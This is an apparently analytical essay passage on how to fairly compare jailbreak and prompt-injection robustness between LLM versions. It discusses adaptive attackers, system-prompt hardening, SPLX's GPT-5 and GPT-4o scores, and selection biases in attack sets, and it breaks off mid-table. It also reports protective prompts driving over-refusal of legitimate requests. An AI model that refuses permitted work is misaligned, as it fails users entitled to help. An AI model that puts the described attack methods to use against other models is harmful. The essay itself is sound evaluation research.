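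Gray Swan supplied a stronger attacker for the screen control test because the earlier version of Shade had stopped succeeding there against Opus 4.5 with thinking. In screen control, Opus 4.6 with thinking scored 0% against the earlier version and 17.8% against the stronger one, so changing the attacker was enough to raise the score. Screen control may well be more dangerous than coding, but these figures cannot establish that because the attackers differed.

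Such mistakes are easy to make when the predecessor's result has already been published. In coding, the attack success rates are 0% for Opus 4.6 and 7.03% for Opus 4.8, but Anthropic had trained a new attacker against Opus 4.6 and older models, and it warns readers not to compare the results with earlier system cards. In the browser, with thinking and no safeguards, the rates per attempt are 0.29% and 31.5%. This apparent hundredfold decline in robustness is not a like-for-like comparison either, because Anthropic had replaced the browser attacks after the old ones almost never succeeded against Opus 4.8.

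Even a test with no adaptive attacker can change. Anthropic measured how often models refuse malicious requests in Claude Code, its programming tool, and reported 95.08% for Opus 4.8. Two months later it updated the test and ran both models on it. Opus 4.8 scored 89.42% and Opus 5 scored 89.00%. Compared with the older figure, Opus 5 would seem to have lost six points. Rerunning the predecessor each time a new model is tested avoids this error.

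Testing both models with the same attacks can favor one of them. Professional red-teamers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed them on other models. The attack success rate was 40.0% for Opus 4.7 and 31.5% for Opus 4.8, partly because the attackers had searched only for the older model's weak points. Anthropic acknowledges that the attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. Although the attacks were replayed, VentureBeat described them as coming from an attacker that adapted in real time. A fairer design gives the same attacker the same budget to develop attacks against each model separately. It must also use the same attacker model in both tests, which the AI4I study of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 did not do.

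The budget should include the work done before the first counted attempt. Shade trained on the same 40 coding scenarios that Anthropic then used to score it, an advantage few real attackers have. The number of attempts also has to match. Attacks succeeded in 62.8% of browser environments within ten attempts each, and in 57.5% of coding scenarios within 200. If the budget is in money, a model that thinks for longer may cost more per attempt and look stronger only because the same budget buys fewer attempts.

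### Identical settings or recommended settings

Testers can defensibly set these conditions in two ways. They can give both models identical settings, in which case the result estimates what changes when a firm replaces only the model, as many do on the day of an upgrade. Or they can run each model as its developer recommends, in which case the result estimates what a customer who follows those recommendations gains or loses by switching.

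Identical settings can be unfair, because people write prompts and tool instructions for the model they have. Claude Code used to attach a reminder to every file the model read, telling it to consider whether the contents were malicious. Anthropic recommended this for Opus 4.6, whose refusal rate for malicious requests rose from 83.20% to 99.59% with the reminder and a protective system prompt. By the time of Opus 4.8, Anthropic had found that the reminder no longer gave a measurable benefit and had removed it. Testing both models with the reminder would therefore put Opus 4.8 in a configuration Anthropic has abandoned, and testing both without it would remove a protection that Opus 4.6 had at release.

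Some settings cannot be identical for both models. A probe, for example, is trained on one model's internal activity and may be useless on another. Testers can match only the rule for choosing the probe, such as using the one each developer ships by default.

Recommended settings have a different weakness, since a successor with stronger filters may win even if the model itself is no more robust. A developer may also favour the new model by spending weeks adjusting its prompt while leaving the old model with whatever prompt the test software used last year. Testers should fix both configurations in advance and spend similar effort on each.

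If there is money for only one design, a firm deciding whether to upgrade should normally test the configurations it would run, while a researcher asking whether the training improved needs identical settings with filters off. If the firm or researcher can afford both designs and the results differ, the difference is worth publishing, since customers can learn from it that the upgrade depends on changing more than the model.

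### A grid of models, settings and attacks

The effect of a setting can depend on the attack, so a grid of results is better than a single rate. Each cell gives the result for one model, in one configuration, against one attack family. Park and colleagues' results are a small example, because they include Llama 3 and its successor, Llama 3.1. The percentages are shares of 50 requests, so each request counts for two percentage points.

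| Attack family | Model | No system prompt | Extraverted personality | Agreeable personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by an attacker model | Llama 3 | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| | Llama 3.1 | 4% | 6% | 2% |
| Search guided by the model's word probabilities | Llama 3 | 88% | 80% | 72% |
| | Llama 3.1 | 90% | 38% | 52% |
| Evolution of human-written jailbreaks | Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Llama 3.1 | 54% | 36% | 2% |

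Llama 3 averages 28% and Llama 3.1 averages 32% across the nine test conditions, but the two models are similarly strong in very few of them. Against the probability-guided search, they are level with no prompt, but Llama 3.1 is far stronger under the extraverted personality. Against evolved jailbreaks, Llama 3.1 is far weaker except under the agreeable personality.

The personality columns may overstate the robustness of both models, because the attacks were prepared with no system prompt, and an attacker who knew the prompt could have adapted to it. The comparison also depends on the choice of requests. On the two other request lists, the probability-guided search succeeded more often against Llama 3.1 than against Llama 3 in every state, including the extraverted one. A grid's results hold only for the requests and judge used to produce them, so its caption should name both.

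To summarise how much a model varies, Park and colleagues propose an index equal to one minus twice the standard deviation of the ASR across states. Against the probability-guided search, Llama 3 scores 0.88 and Llama 3.1 scores 0.62. The newer model scores lower because the personalities made it *harder* to break, so the lower score does not show that it is less dependable. For a safety decision, each model's highest ASR across the states is more useful, and the two are almost equal, at 88% and 90%.

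The number of combinations to test grows quickly with each added setting. Two models, with thinking on and off, safeguards on and off, and three kinds of task, make 24 combinations. A tester who cannot test them all can start from the configuration that will go into use and change one setting at a time. This saves work but can miss effects that appear only in some combinations. For example, a tester who started with Opus 4.8 in coding would have found that thinking helps, and would have had no reason to suspect that it hurts in a browser.

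## Hardening: how a protective prompt changes the ranking

A protective system prompt is the easiest form of hardening to apply, because anyone who runs a chatbot can write one without access to the model's training. Like thinking, it helps some models far more than others. Adding protective prompts to both the predecessor and the successor may therefore widen, close or reverse the gap between them.

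### How a protective prompt is written and tuned

A protective prompt combines the operator's ordinary instructions with rules about what the model must refuse. *System Prompt Hardening* (2024), by the security company SplxAI (now SPLX), uses an invented travel assistant as an example. The assistant's original prompt was one short paragraph with a name, a website and a secret key for looking up prices. The hardened version tells the assistant to keep its instructions confidential, stay on topic, avoid mentioning competitors and give no links outside the travel company's own domain. It also tells the assistant to ask users to rephrase messages that are encoded, suspicious or not in English.

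SplxAI sells a tool that writes these rules. The operator first attacks the assistant with SplxAI's probes, sets of automated attacks grouped by risk. The tool then adds rules aimed at the probes that succeeded. Without those results, according to SplxAI, it can do little more than tidy up the prompt. SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025) describes a loop in which the tool rewrites the prompt and "retests until the model resists the original attacks".

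Hardening cut the share of successful attacks on the travel assistant from about two-thirds to 22%, and on a second version with a better original prompt from about two-thirds to 15%. SplxAI ran 1,987 attacks on the first version before hardening and 1,610 after, so the two sets of attacks were not the same. The attacks run after hardening were also of the same kinds that the tool had just used to write the rules.

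Academic researchers have automated the same work. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) describes one method that tunes a protective prefix on harmful and harmless prompts together, and another that alternates between improving the attack and improving the defence. Most such methods produce a text that stays the same when attackers change their approach.

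### Why one prompt protects models unequally

A protective prompt works only if the model follows it when a user or a web page gives conflicting instructions. An input filter, which SplxAI compares to a firewall, blocks the same message whichever model is behind it.

Model developers therefore train models to rank instructions by their source. In the ranking that OpenAI uses in *IH-Challenge* (2026), system instructions come first, followed by those of the developer who builds on the model, and then the user's. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), also from OpenAI, compared training a model on such a ranking with stating the ranking in the system prompt. Training made the model much more robust, and in some cases also stating the ranking in the trained model's system prompt helped further.

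Models differ in how well they have learned this. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) covers eight models given conflicting system and user instructions about format, wording and style. Some favoured the system's instruction, some the user's, and others neither. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user. A protective prompt would probably do little for such a model, although none of these conflicts concerned safety.

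*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations for the security company HiddenLayer. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with a user, but followed the user's request in only 69.6% of conflicts with instructions in text returned by a tool. Stricter system prompts, with warnings that tool output is untrusted, helped some models but not others. The benefit also depended on how the injected instruction reached the model.

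These differences can change a ranking. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) tested whether five models would correctly report the verdict of a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, when given injected text designed to make them report the opposite. All five models received the same hardened prompt.

| Model | Answers flipped, original prompt | Answers flipped, hardened prompt |
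|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53% | 6% |
| Llama | 54% | 24% |
| Gemma | 81% | 14% |
| gpt-oss | 91% | 26% |

DeepSeek-R1 and Llama were almost equally vulnerable without hardening, but with the hardened prompt Llama gave four times as many wrong answers as DeepSeek-R1. Gemma was much weaker than Llama without hardening and clearly stronger with it.

A protective prompt can make injections more successful. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025), a short reminder raised the success rate of injections against Llama 3 8B from 16.4% to 19.8% on one benchmark and from 29.6% to 42.2% on another. On a second model, the same reminder lowered the rate on the first benchmark from 26.6% to 23.3%. The reminder did not protect Llama 3 8B against the automated search GCG, which succeeded 96.6% of the time with the reminder and 94.7% with no defence.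 Training the model to ignore injected instructions cut GCG's success rate to under 5%.

### SPLX's test of GPT-5 and GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The next day, SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) compared it with GPT-4o, using more than 1,000 attack scenarios in each of three configurations: no system prompt, a basic prompt with minimal safety instructions, and a hardened prompt.

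SPLX scored four categories, and higher scores are better. Security covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and access to sensitive data, while safety covers harmful content and misuse. Hallucination and trustworthiness covers false information, spam and manipulation. Business alignment measures whether a company's chatbot refuses tasks outside its domain, avoids promoting competitors and protects internal information.

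| Configuration | Model | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | GPT-5 | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | 1.74 |
| | GPT-4o | 29 | 81.95 | 20.06 | 0.00 |
| Basic prompt | GPT-5 | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 43.06 |
| | GPT-4o | 81 | 52.37 | 94.54 | 72.03 |
| Hardened prompt | GPT-5 | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 67.32 |
| | GPT-4o | 97 | 94.40 | 97.62 | 98.82 |

GPT-5 scored 100 for hallucination and trustworthiness with either prompt. SPLX published no score in that category for GPT-5 without a prompt, and none at all for GPT-4o.

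GPT-4o's overall lead over GPT-5 was 18 points with no prompt, 24 with the basic prompt and 42 with the hardened one. Moving from the basic to the hardened prompt raised GPT-4o's score by 16 points and lowered GPT-5's by 2, a drop that may be due to chance.

Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor, here hardening, depends on another, here the model. One model gained 16 points and the other lost 2, so the average gain of 7 points describes neither. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two changes, 16 − (−2) = 18 points, which is also how much the gap between the models grew. If hardening had helped both models equally, the gap would have stayed at 24 points.

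The scale's upper limit of 100 can't explain this interaction. A model close to 100 has little room to improve, but GPT-4o had only 19 points left to gain and gained 16 of them, while GPT-5 had 43 left and gained none.

The hardened prompt kept both models to their assigned business much better than the basic one did, raising business alignment by 24.3 points for GPT-5 and 26.8 for GPT-4o. It gave GPT-5 far less protection against attack than it gave GPT-4o, with security gains of 12.1 and 42.0 points respectively. In safety, GPT-5 lost 5.6 points while GPT-4o gained 3.1.

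### Does the test show that GPT-4o is the most robust?

SPLX concluded that "GPT-4o remains the most robust model under SPLX's red teaming". GPT-4o had the higher overall score in all three configurations, but how strongly that supports the conclusion is a separate question.

SPLX sells hardening, and it also wrote the attacks, produced the hardened prompt and scored the results. GPT-5's poor score with that prompt is awkward for SPLX, although the company uses it to recommend another of its products, a real-time filter. SPLX published no attack set, error bars or weights, and in April 2025 it described its full list of scenarios as its intellectual property. It also left out the models' settings. GPT-5 switches between a quick model and a slower reasoning model, and SPLX does not state which answered the attacks.

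Hardening lowered GPT-5's overall score from 57 to 55, but this result depends on the missing weights. A plain average of the four category scores would have risen from 60.9 to 68.6. Safety was the only category whose score fell. If SPLX used a weighted average with the same weights both times, safety must count more than twice as much as security and more than four times as much as business alignment. An operator who cares equally about all four categories would conclude that hardening helped GPT-5.

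GPT-4o's lead without a prompt comes mostly from its security score of 81.95. A month earlier, SplxAI had given the same model a security score of 33.78 without a prompt, as the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reported at the time. GPT-4o's safety and business scores hardly changed between the two tests. The attacks may have changed, OpenAI may have updated the model, or one of the figures may be wrong. Using the weights implied by the no-prompt scores, putting the earlier security score into the August comparison would cut GPT-4o's lead from 18 points to about 10.

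Oddly, GPT-4o's security score also fell, from 81.95 to 52.37, when SPLX added the basic prompt. SPLX's *Can Claude Opus 4.1 Be Secured for Enterprise Use?* (2025) explains a similar fall for an Anthropic model, from 78.61 to 53.27. Some attacks, such as attempts to extract the system prompt, can only run when there is a system prompt, so the basic configuration faced additional, more advanced attacks. If SPLX did the same in the GPT-5 test, the rises from 11 to 57 and from 29 to 81 reflect both the prompt and a change in the attacks. Comparisons between models in the same configuration would still be sound.

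This probably also explains why SPLX did not test hallucination on Opus 4.1 without a prompt, which left that value missing. Business alignment scores also mean little without a prompt, because a model cannot keep to a company's business if nobody has told it what the business is. The scores of 1.74 and 0.00 are therefore unsurprising. SPLX had stopped scoring business alignment without a prompt by October 2025, when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5.

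It is also unclear whose basic prompt SPLX used, so the score of 57 should not be read as a score for ChatGPT. SPLX calls the prompt minimal and generic in one place and refers to OpenAI's "internal prompt layer" in another. UNU, the United Nations University, took it to be ChatGPT's standard protection. Yet SPLX's *GLM-4.5. Can It Pass the Enterprise AI Security Test* (2025), published three days after the GPT-5 results, describes a basic prompt modelled on the security instructions that software companies in finance usually write.

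The same test of GLM-4.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, undermines the claim that GPT-4o was the most robust model. With a hardened prompt, GLM-4.5 scored 95.48 for security, 99.86 for safety and 99.82 for business alignment, slightly above GPT-4o in every category. Without a prompt, GLM-4.5 scored only 1.64 for security, while GPT-4o scored 81.95. GLM-4.5's small lead with the hardened prompt may be due to chance, but hardening at least closed a security gap of about 80 points.

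Some press reports made the GPT-5 result look more precise than it was. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* subtracted the overall scores from 100 and reported that GPT-5 failed 89% of the time with no prompt, 43% with the basic prompt and 45% with the hardened one. SecurityBuzz's *Researchers Expose GPT-5 Jailbreak Flaws, Outperformed by Hardened GPT-4o* called the 89% a jailbreak success rate. But the overall score combines several categories with unknown weights, and jailbreaks are only part of one category. If the category scores are pass rates, GPT-5 failed about 98% of the security scenarios and 86% of the safety scenarios, not 89% of either. SecureWorld's *GPT-5 Under the Microscope* (2025) more carefully reported a score of 11 out of 100 and noted that GPT-5's safety score fell under hardening.

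### OpenAI's reply and SPLX's other tests

In CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had tested GPT-5 with StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark, and was continually improving its safeguards. The reply, as reported, did not address SPLX's scores. Microsoft had said that GPT-5 was among the safest models OpenAI had made, based on Microsoft's own red-teaming. SPLX's chief technology officer, Ante Gojsalic, suggested that both companies had probably run narrow tests with little relevance to industry.

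The two accounts may be compatible. Microsoft cited attacks aimed at generating malware and automating fraud, while SPLX's overall score also reflects off-topic answers and mentions of competitors.

Nobody appears to have replicated SPLX's comparison, which would be hard to do without its attacks and prompts. Other results bear on it only loosely. VentureBeat reports that the technology company Fujitsu found GPT-5 vulnerable to about 20% of the injection attacks it tried. That is a far better result than SPLX's security scores suggest, but the attacks were different. VentureBeat also reports that GPT-4o was among the models that cooperated with misuse when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. This suggests that GPT-4o is not especially safe, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 is more robust.

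SPLX's own tests of other models are the best available check. They include a July test of Grok 4, August tests of GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and Opus 4.1, and *How Safe Is Anthropic’s “Safest” Model?* (2025), on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each cell below gives the score with the basic prompt, then with the hardened one.

| Model | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.27 → 55.40 | 57.15 → 51.57 | 43.06 → 67.32 |
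| GPT-4o | 52.37 → 94.40 | 94.54 → 97.62 | 72.03 → 98.82 |
| Grok 4 | 90.74 → 93.60 | 98.81 → 100 | 86.18 → 98.20 |
| GLM-4.5 | 54.11 → 95.48 | 98.94 → 99.86 | 96.41 → 99.82 |
| Kimi K2 | 44.56 → 59.52 | 65.08 → 82.70 | 72.52 → 86.39 |
| Opus 4.1 | 53.27 → 87.61 | 99.30 → 99.66 | 83.16 → 89.44 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 38.91 → 82.65 | 96.43 → 100 | 70.95 → 93.40 |

The score levels are not strictly comparable, because SPLX ran the tests over several months and tripled the number of scenarios for the two Claude models. The direction of change is still informative. GPT-5 was not the only model with a small gain, since Kimi K2 also remained weak in security after hardening, but of the 21 pairs of scores, only GPT-5's safety score fell. Either GPT-5 responded unusually badly to this kind of prompt, or something was wrong with the prompt it received.

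According to CyberSecTools' directory entry *Zscaler SPLX AI Model Security*, SPLX's benchmark is still available after the dispute. The security company Zscaler now offers it as a product, with the same three kinds of system prompt.

### Tuning on the wrong model or on the test

SPLX states that it applied its hardening tool to GPT-5 but does not explain where GPT-4o's hardened prompt came from. The company may have tuned a prompt for each model, tuned one on GPT-5 and reused it on GPT-4o, or reused rules it had developed earlier on GPT-4o. In that last case, part of the 42-point gap would come from a prompt that suits GPT-4o.

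Four months earlier, SplxAI's *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025) had shown how large this effect can be. SplxAI hardened a prompt for an invented finance chatbot running on GPT-4o, then used it unchanged with the newer GPT-4.1. The newer model failed at least twice as many tests. SplxAI then edited the prompt to follow OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1, which made the results worse. GPT-4.1 completed nearly 30% of requests outside the chatbot's purpose, compared with about 9% for GPT-4o.

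Finally, SplxAI wrote a new prompt for GPT-4.1 from scratch, and the model rejected most of the attacks. A SplxAI data scientist says in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* that the work took his team four to five hours. SplxAI says GPT-4.1 needed explicit rules because it follows instructions more literally, whereas GPT-4o could infer from a few examples what else it should refuse. The test shows that a successor can fail badly with its predecessor's prompt and recover with one written for it. It does not show which model is more robust when each has a prompt written for it, because the company never ran GPT-4o with the new prompt.

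The other danger is tuning the prompt on the test. According to SPLX's manual, *Prompt Hardening*, the tool uses the results of earlier probe runs to strengthen the prompt. If SPLX then scored the hardened models with the same probes, GPT-4o's 97 would be an overestimate of how well its prompt stops new attacks.

GPT-5's score of 55 is harder to explain this way. If the tool had kept rewriting the prompt until GPT-5 resisted the original attacks, GPT-5 should have scored much higher on them. The loop may have ended before that point, as SPLX had little time: it published its results one day after the model's release. If so, the gap may partly reflect how much work had gone into each model's prompt.

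Researchers, as well as vendors, sometimes test a defence on the attacks used to build it. In one experiment, *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) gave one Gemma model 100 different system prompts, then optimised and evaluated defences for each variant on the same 99 attacks. By contrast, the jailbreak experiment in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trained a model on disguised versions of 100 harmful requests and tested it on 100 different ones. Work on training has a clear convention of keeping training and test sets separate, and prompt tuning needs it just as much.

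In a better test of GPT-5 and GPT-4o, the tester would divide the attacks before tuning the prompt and keep one part, the held-out set, hidden from both the tuning tool and its operators. The held-out set should include whole attack families that are absent from the tuning attacks, because a prompt that forbids one encoding may stop every attack that uses it but do nothing against persuasion. The difference between the scores on the tuning attacks and on the held-out set then shows how far the prompt was fitted to the test.

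Second, the tester would tune one prompt for each model, with the same number of rounds and amount of human help, and then run both prompts on both models. These invented scores on a held-out set illustrate what the test could reveal.

| Model | Prompt tuned on predecessor | Prompt tuned on successor |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 90 | 78 |
| Successor | 55 | 88 |

A tester who used only the predecessor's prompt would report a gap of 35 points. When each model has its own prompt, both do well and the gap is 2 points. If the successor had stayed at 55 even with its own prompt, the tester could reasonably conclude that it was harder to protect with a prompt. The first column is also useful in practice because it estimates what happens to a firm that upgrades without rewriting its prompt.

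*How well do today's frontier and small LLMs defend their system prompts*, from the makers of the MEGA Security tool, reports a test closer to this design. The developers tuned a separate prompt for each of eight models in three roles, using one set of attacks for tuning and another for scoring. The models blocked 50% to 91% of attacks before tuning and 91% to 100% afterwards. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from last place to a tie for first, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from third to last.

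These results also come from the makers of the tool under test. The attacks used for scoring were not fully held out, because the tool accepted a new prompt only if its score on them did not drop too far. Three models reached 100%, so the test had become too easy to rank them. Still, the results support the suspicion that a ranking of models with untuned prompts may change once the prompts are tuned.

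### The cost in refused requests

None of SPLX's four categories shows whether a hardened model still answers its customers. Some of GPT-4o's 16-point gain may therefore have come from refusing more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones.

SPLX's hardened prompt for the finance chatbot, for example, tells it to refuse any message that is not in English or that mixes languages. This blocks attacks written in other languages, but also turns away a customer who asks about an investment in Spanish. When SplxAI introduced its tool in 2024, it checked that the travel assistant still answered permitted questions and reported no loss of function, but it published no refusal rate. In its work on GPT-4.1, the company acknowledged that it could focus on security alone, whereas a real operator would also have to test how well the chatbot did its job.

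A protective prompt can make a model refuse legitimate requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that call software functions, includes a protective prompt that tells the model to refuse at any sign of malicious intent. Of 176 legitimate tasks that only looked sensitive, GPT-5.4 refused 18 (10.23%) without the prompt and 40 (22.73%) with it. Its score for completing the tasks fell from 74.01% to 64.15%.

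*Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a different paper with the same main title, studies diffusion language models, which do not write strictly from left to right as most chatbots do. Without a defence, the model refused 12.22% of the harmless but suspicious-sounding requests in a benchmark called XSTest. One protective prompt raised that rate by 8.34 percentage points and the other by 16.11. With either prompt, the model refused less than 1% of ordinary problems in reasoning, mathematics and programming, so an operator who tested only those would have missed the increase.

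Hardening does not have to increase refusals. The MEGA Security tool rejects a new prompt if false refusals rise too far, and in its test GPT-5.5 went from refusing 27% of harmless requests to refusing none. These rates are rough because the test used only 16 harmless requests per role.

Testers can account for false refusals by tuning both models' prompts to the same false-refusal rate, say 3%, and then comparing how many attacks succeed. Where that is impractical, they can report each model's false-refusal rate alongside its attack success rate. A bank might well prefer a successor that blocks 90% of attacks and refuses 3% of legitimate requests over a predecessor that blocks 97% and refuses 20%.

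## Choosing the attacks

The ranking of two models can depend mostly on where the attacks came from, even when the tester matches every setting and gives each model a prompt tuned for it. Attacks come from four main sources: static sets, attacks transferred from another model, automated attackers that adapt to the model being tested, and human experts.

### Four sources of attacks

| Source | Cost | Repeatability | Likely bias |
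|---|---|---|---|
| Static attack set | Low | High, since the text never changes | Favours a model whose developer trained on the set or on similar attacks |
| Attacks transferred from another model | Low, once someone has developed them | High | Favours models that differ from the source model |
| Automated adaptive attacker | Moderate to very high | Moderate, since a second run produces different attacks | Favours models whose weak points this attacker tends to miss |
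| Human experts | High | Low, since people learn and cannot repeat a first attempt | Favours the model the experts know less well |

In practice the first two rows overlap. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that the fixed lists in common use contain attacks that worked on some earlier model when the list came out. A static set is therefore often a transferred set whose source model nobody recorded. If the source was the predecessor or a close relative of it, the set favours the successor.

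An automated attacker repeatedly proposes attacks, scores the model's responses, and keeps and revises the most promising candidates. Some attackers make far more attempts than others. The search method GCG makes 512 queries at each of its 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce one short string to add to a request. Another attacker, a language model that Nasr and colleagues trained on its own results, ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case, or 160 attempts in all.

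The choice of attacker can matter as much as the choice of attacks. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which seven language models each wrote 1,000 questions meant to draw toxic answers about women. When the same four chatbots were ranked using each set, the results were highly sensitive to which model had written the questions. A tester can repeat a result with the same automated attacker, but a different attacker may produce a different ranking.

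Human experts are still the most effective source of attacks, though the evidence is less direct than it looks. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants tried to inject instructions into defended systems. The participants beat every challenge. On a selected subset, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the humans collectively in 100%. The human figure combines the work of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that one expert would outperform the software or that the two had comparable budgets.

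Human attackers can also overturn a conclusion drawn from a static set of attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that models given a prompt encouraging harmless behaviour were not significantly harder for red-teamers to break than plain models. The same researchers had earlier concluded from static tests that such a prompt was an effective safety measure. The models are now obsolete, but a firm that has tested its protective prompt only against a fixed list could make the same mistake today.

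### How equal models come to look unequal

Suppose two equally robust models are tested on the same 1,000 attacks. Each model fails against 10% of them, and whether an attack breaks one model is independent of whether it breaks the other.

| | Breaks the successor | Fails against the successor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the predecessor | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Fails against the predecessor | 90 | 810 | 900 |
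| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Now suppose the tester keeps only the 100 or so attacks that broke the predecessor, perhaps because only those are in the bug reports, and runs them on the successor. About ten succeed. The predecessor's attack success rate on this set is 100% and the successor's is about 10%, so the new model looks ten times safer even though the two are equally robust.

The missing evidence is in the second row. Another 90 attacks break only the successor, and the tester has thrown them away.

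*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that if a model makes any errors on language tasks, someone can build a test from those errors on which it scores zero. The predecessor's 100% likewise results from how the tester chose the attacks and doesn't measure how weak the model is.

Real models from one developer probably share many weaknesses, which makes the bias smaller. If 60 of the 100 selected attacks also broke the successor, the attack success rates would be 100% for the old model and 60% for the new one. The selection alone would still make the new model look much better. The bias disappears only if every attack that breaks one model also breaks the other.

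Part of the bias can also come from luck. Models answer with some randomness, so an attack that worked once may fail the next time. Suppose each of 1,000 attacks has a 10% chance of working on every attempt, against either model. The 100 that worked on the predecessor are then no better than the other 900, and rerunning them would produce about ten successes against each model. A tester who reruns them on the predecessor removes this part of the bias, but one who copies the predecessor's result from the original log reports a success rate of 100% against the predecessor and about 10% against the new model. Rerunning does not remove the bias from attacks that exploit something particular to the predecessor.

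Selection can also fill a test with doubtful cases. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed the easy examples from test sets, using each of 18 models in turn to decide which were easy. The ranking of models could change depending on which model was used as the filter. The filter also kept too many examples on which human annotators disagreed. Red-teaming probably has a similar problem. If a judge wrongly counts one of the predecessor's harmless answers as a successful attack, that attack enters the selected set, and the successor may look better only because the judge doesn't repeat the mistake.

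This kind of selection is common and often sensible. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes the Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations that OpenAI built around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. Such a set is useful for checking whether known problems persist, but it favors any later model over the models whose failures were used to build it. The bias should be weaker between two models that both came after the set, as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 probably did, and OpenAI reports that they perform about equally on it.

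The newsletter writer thezvi notes the same bias in a test of factual accuracy in *GPT 5.5*. OpenAI ran the test on conversations in which users had flagged errors by its earlier models, which in theory gives any new model a small edge.

Another OpenAI test uses conversations broadly representative of recent GPT-5.4 use, rather than ones selected for failures, and has GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each. The test is better suited to studying ordinary use than attacks, because most users aren't attacking the model. The earlier turns also come from conversations with GPT-5.4, so an attacker's attempts to wear down the model's resistance would have been aimed at GPT-5.4.

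### The opposite bias

Before a release, red-teamers usually concentrate on the new model. They may spend weeks finding attacks that work on it and then replay those attacks on the predecessor. In the example above, this means keeping the 100 attacks that broke the successor. The successor's ASR is then 100% and the predecessor's 10%, and a developer might delay a good model because it seems ten times worse than its predecessor.

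Knowing the direction of the bias is useful even when nobody can measure its size. If testers developed the attacks on the successor and it still does better than the predecessor, the choice of attacks cannot explain the result, because it put the successor at a disadvantage. If they developed the attacks on the predecessor, as with the browser attacks on Opus 4.7, an equally large improvement is much weaker evidence that the successor is more robust.

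### Searching both models equally

The most direct remedy is to search for attacks on each model separately, with the same attackers, budget and information about the defences. In the example, a search through all 1,000 candidates would find about 100 working attacks on each model, and the tester would correctly report a tie.

Equal effort is easier to arrange with automated attacks than with human red-teamers. Someone who attacks the predecessor first will use what they learned when they attack the successor. Testers can have half the team start with each model and, where possible, hide which model is which. They can't easily correct for the years of practice that many red-teamers have had on older models.

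Another remedy is to pool the attacks found on each model, run all of them on both, and record which model each was found on. In an invented example, testers develop 100 attacks on each model and get the following results from a fresh run.

| Attacks | Predecessor's ASR | Successor's ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Developed on the predecessor | 80% | 30% |
| Developed on the successor | 24% | 70% |
| Pool of 100 from each | 52% | 50% |
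| Pool of 150 from the predecessor and 50 from the successor | 66% | 40% |

Each model is weakest against the attacks developed on it. The two models score almost the same on the balanced pool, but the successor leads by 26 points on the unbalanced one, even though the models and the types of attack are the same. A reader who sees only the pooled rate cannot detect this. If testers report which model each attack was developed on, anyone can recalculate the rates for a balanced pool.

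Balancing the pool can also hide a difference in how hard the two models are to attack. If the same effort produces 100 working attacks on the predecessor and only 20 on the successor, that difference is the main result. Testers should report it before they search for another 80 attacks on the successor.

The tester can also use fresh held-out attacks, which neither developer has trained on and nobody has selected by whether they worked on either model. Ideally, the attack writers create them after both models are final, without seeing earlier results for either. Many of these attacks will fail against both models, so the tester needs more of them to detect a difference between the models. The attacks also stop being fresh with use, because running them on a hosted model reveals them to its provider, and keeping the successful ones for next year creates a new selected set.

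### How a static set ages

A static set of attacks gradually loses its value as developers train on it, or on similar attacks, and scores approach the maximum. Training on known attacks is reasonable and may well make a model safer, but the test then measures how well the model learned those attacks.

If a set of attacks is published after the predecessor's training but before the successor's, only the successor could have learned from it, so the successor has an advantage even when both models face the same test.

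OpenAI's reports show that one test after another has stopped being informative. *ChatGPT agent* reports that OpenAI's recent models performed almost perfectly on its standard set of disallowed requests. The set was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety, so OpenAI planned to stop publishing results on it.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, tested resistance to jailbreaks with an adapted version of the academic benchmark StrongReject. Too many of the benchmark's examples had become easy, so OpenAI removed those on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe. Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced the test with harder attacks that develop over several turns of conversation.

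Removing easy examples in this way can be harmless or badly misleading, depending on which models are used to filter them. Suppose 40 of 1,000 attacks break the predecessor and 20 break the successor, with 10 breaking both.

| Attacks kept | Number | Predecessor's ASR | Successor's ASR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 4% | 2% | 2 |
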